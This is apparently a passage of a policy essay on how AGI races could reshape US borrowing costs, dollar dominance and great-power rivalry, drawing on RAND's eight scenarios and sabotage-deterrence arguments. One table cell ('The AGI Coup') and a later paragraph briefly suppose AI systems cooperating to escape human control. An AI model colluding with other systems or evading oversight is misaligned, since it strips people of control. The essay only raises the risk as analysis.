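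Rivals might also try to stop a country before it reaches AGI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states will sabotage any rival that seems about to gain dominance through AI. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter states from seeking such dominance, an arrangement the paper calls "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

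The nuclear comparison is weaker than it sounds, because a missile launch is visible within minutes, whereas a government may not know how close its rival is to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that cyberattacks might not stop a programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But either might take the risk if the other's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, adds to the danger.

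CNAS recommends preparing for both sabotage and diffusion. It wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Cooperation is also possible. In the game models in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), rivals have more reason to hold back once the risks of misuse and loss of control build up for everyone.

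These writers mostly don't discuss the financial effects of threatening sabotage. Foreigners own about $17 trillion of American shares, and much of the shares' recent value depends on AI. A credible threat to American data centres would also put those savings at risk.

### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight scenarios that differ in how many actors develop AGI and who gains power from it. The RAND researchers interviewed 26 experts and chose the scenarios for their possible impact rather than their likelihood.

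| Who gains | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | A coalition of democracies restricts chips and stays ahead | "The New '90s": Washington controls AGI directly, and others trail by more than a year |
| Its adversaries | "Cold War 2": China draws level in economic and military power | "Authoritarian Advantage": AGI suits centralised regimes |
| Neither side | "The Wild Frontier": AGI is cheap and spreads to criminals and small states | "The AGI Coup": AI systems cooperate to escape human control |
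| Nobody, because development stops | "The Corked Bottle": an accident leads to a treaty that both sides partly evade | "Mushroom Cloud Computing": fear of permanent inferiority drives China to risk war |

Pavel and colleagues think the degree of centralisation is perhaps the most important factor and that export controls can influence it. The American lead in "The New '90s" is larger than the actual gap, which has averaged seven months since 2023. Foreign countries in that scenario are also years behind in using AGI, whereas today the United States ranks only 21st in the share of people who use AI.

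CNAS is more cautious, arguing that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and that this might sometimes fail.

### What would happen to the four advantages?

The United States now borrows cheaply, sells much of its debt to foreigners, avoids outside constraint and writes many of the rules. RAND's scenarios are about power more than public finance, so the effects in this table are inferences from the earlier evidence on currencies and debt:

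| Situation | Cheap borrowing | Foreign purchases of debt | Freedom from constraint | Rule-making |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States keeps its lead | Valuable during the build-up, trivial later | Needed at first, then hardly at all | Almost complete | Very strong |
| The American lead spreads | Continues to shrink | Continue while savers lack an alternative | Much as now | Weaker, because customers can switch |
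| China leads | Shrinks faster | Fall, but savers have few places to go | Much reduced | Moves towards Beijing |
| A company leads, or nobody is in control | Depends on the power to tax AI | Move to company shares, or to gold | Limited by the company | With the company, or lost |

### If the United States keeps its lead

A very rich leading country would have little use for foreigners' savings. Foreigners now hold about $16 trillion of safe American debt, which on the high estimate saves Americans $317 billion a year. If the American economy grew tenfold while foreigners doubled their holdings, the annual saving would rise to $634 billion but fall from about 1% of GDP to 0.2%. The $31.7 trillion that the government now owes to lenders outside the government would be about 10% of GDP.

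Most of the hegemon tax would then come from AI, through the prices and conditions that other countries had to accept. If AI made up 20% of a foreign company's costs and the United States supplied 95% of it, losing access would cost the company roughly 30%, compared with 7.5% for finance, according to a rough calculation using Clayton and colleagues' formula for a hegemon's power. A government threatened with losing access to AI would find it very hard to refuse a tax exemption or a change in its laws.

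Such strength would also make American bonds riskier to hold. Governments repay foreigners partly because they want to borrow again. A country that no longer needed foreign savings would not have that reason to repay, and if it also had a decisive strategic advantage, it would have little reason to fear retaliation. It could freeze another country's reserves, as the United States and its allies did with Russia's in 2022, or charge foreign holders something like Miran's user fee. Foreign savers would have to rely on its goodwill, its courts and its concern for its reputation.

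Savers could start to worry about how the United States will treat them after AGI long before AGI makes the country richer. Someone who buys a 30-year bond in 2027 has to think about what the American government will be like in 2057. If savers expect it to be all-powerful and indifferent to them, they will ask for more interest now. The United States would then face higher rates during the build-up to AGI, when its companies and the Treasury both need large sums. Frightened savers would leave before AGI, when foreign money is most useful to the United States.

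Fear could also push foreign money into American companies. A Korean household that expects these companies to own most of the world's future output has a strong reason to buy shares in them while it can. So a secure American lead would probably make capital cheaper for AI companies, but it could raise or lower the Treasury's borrowing costs. Foreign shareholders would also depend on the US government's goodwill, since it could tax the profits or restrict who may own the shares.

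### If the lead spreads

In the situation most like the present one, Germany, Japan and China would get much the same AI a few months after America, and their economies would also grow faster. Debt would become easier to carry for all of them, not only for America. Demand for capital would rise in many countries at once, which would tend to push up interest rates.

American rule-making would suffer most. In the example above, if the United States' share of foreign AI supply falls from 95% to 60%, the loss it can threaten falls from about 30% to 9%. Cheap open-weight models are the obvious way for this to happen, and *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that they may undercut America's bet on having the best models. A British estimate quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking tasks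 in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

But Chinese models are no longer always cheaper. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on the Artificial Analysis index and costs an average of $1.01 per task, while the Chinese model GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08. If this lasts, customers will have less reason to switch to Chinese models, and the American lead will erode more slowly than in 2025.

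The dollar would probably keep its role, because AGI would not give savers a better alternative. A German company with excellent robots would still need somewhere safe to put its money. A joint European bond market depends more on agreement between governments than on technology.

### If China leads

CNAS describes AGI as a rising priority for Beijing, but not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never become so. China could still get ahead if building machines proved to be the decisive step, because its developers concentrate on robots and manufacturing.

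In RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage" scenario, China wins influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared computing. The United States struggles with unemployment and disinformation, and tries to replace Chinese goods with its own. Its costs rise, its economy slows, and its allies, who trade heavily with China, distance themselves from it. All of these developments would worry holders of American bonds.

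Even so, foreigners could not easily move their savings to China. China already saves more than it invests at home, so it has little reason to lift its limits on money crossing the border. Opening its bond market would push up the yuan and hurt its exporters, although this might matter less if China had the world's cheapest robots. China could therefore write many of the rules for AI long before it issued the leading currency.

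The Treasury could lose its cheap credit in the meantime. The interest rate rise of 0.87 percentage points in Jiang and colleagues' model would eventually cost about $275 billion a year on today's debt held outside the government. A poorer and more divided United States would find this much harder to pay than one in the middle of an AI boom.

A Chinese lead might not last either. The arguments for diffusion also apply to Chinese technology, and American companies would have more computing power to run whatever they managed to copy. 虎嗅网 reports an estimate that a leading American laboratory has over 36 times as much computing power as DeepSeek.

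### If a company leads, or nobody is in control

Davidson thinks a single company could conceivably outgrow the world, though he considers it unlikely. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI and then, before it lost that monopoly, more machines and buildings than everyone else combined. He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion and had nine months to pass that total would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimates that capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months.

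A company could become very powerful well short of that. The US government would have strong security reasons to intervene, and if it succeeded, the result would resemble an ordinary American lead. If it failed, it could tax the company only as much as the company allowed. Lenders judge a government by what it can collect, so they would charge the Treasury higher interest. Some savers might prefer the company's bonds, or tokens it promised to redeem for computing. Foreigners already hold on to private dollar debt while pulling back from Treasuries, so this would be a large extension of an existing trend.

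In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is so cheap that governments cannot control who has it. They spend heavily to protect themselves from criminals and small groups with new abilities, and no state can promise to keep order, so government bonds are a worse store of value than land or gold. The United States might still have the best credit among governments, but only because the others have become even weaker.

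If AI systems escape human control, currencies and bonds may become worthless. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They regard this danger as the main reason not to race, because faster development leaves less time for safety work whichever country is ahead. Even if AI never escapes control, fear of extinction could raise the interest rates the Treasury pays.

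### When might lenders change sides?

In Pflueger and Yared's model, lenders favour the likely winner of a war. This suggests that news about AGI could turn lenders against the United States if it made the country look less likely to win, though Pflueger and Yared do not draw this conclusion themselves.

Suppose lenders at first give the United States an 88% chance of winning a war with China. Then China announces AGI, and they lower it to 27%. If lenders value money twice as highly in wartime, each $100 that the Treasury promises to repay would raise:

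| Chance of war in each period | Before the news | After the news | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $108 | $95 | $12 |
| 30% | $123 | $86 | $37 |

When war is three times as likely, the same bad news about America's position in the race raises American borrowing costs three times as much. A race that increases the fear of war therefore makes those costs much more sensitive to which country seems to be winning.

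A self-fulfilling switch also requires high debt capacity and weapons that lose their value quickly. AGI could bring about both, because the promise of fast growth would let governments borrow more against future taxes, and rapid invention would make existing fleets and missiles obsolete. A wide American lead in technology would still make a switch less likely. The danger is therefore greatest when the lead is narrow or uncertain and borrowing is heavy, which was fairly close to the situation in mid-2026.

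An important weakness of the model is its assumption that the winner of a war can repay its debts. After a nuclear war, it's possible that neither side could. If lenders gave each country a 20% chance of repaying after a war, and the chance of war were 30%, each would raise $76 for every $100 it promised to repay. Savers would then avoid both rivals and buy gold or a neutral country's bonds.

Neither the Dutch nor the British case includes such a switch in peacetime. Björkegren's study of model releases shows no sign that lenders see Chinese progress in AI as a threat to American debt.
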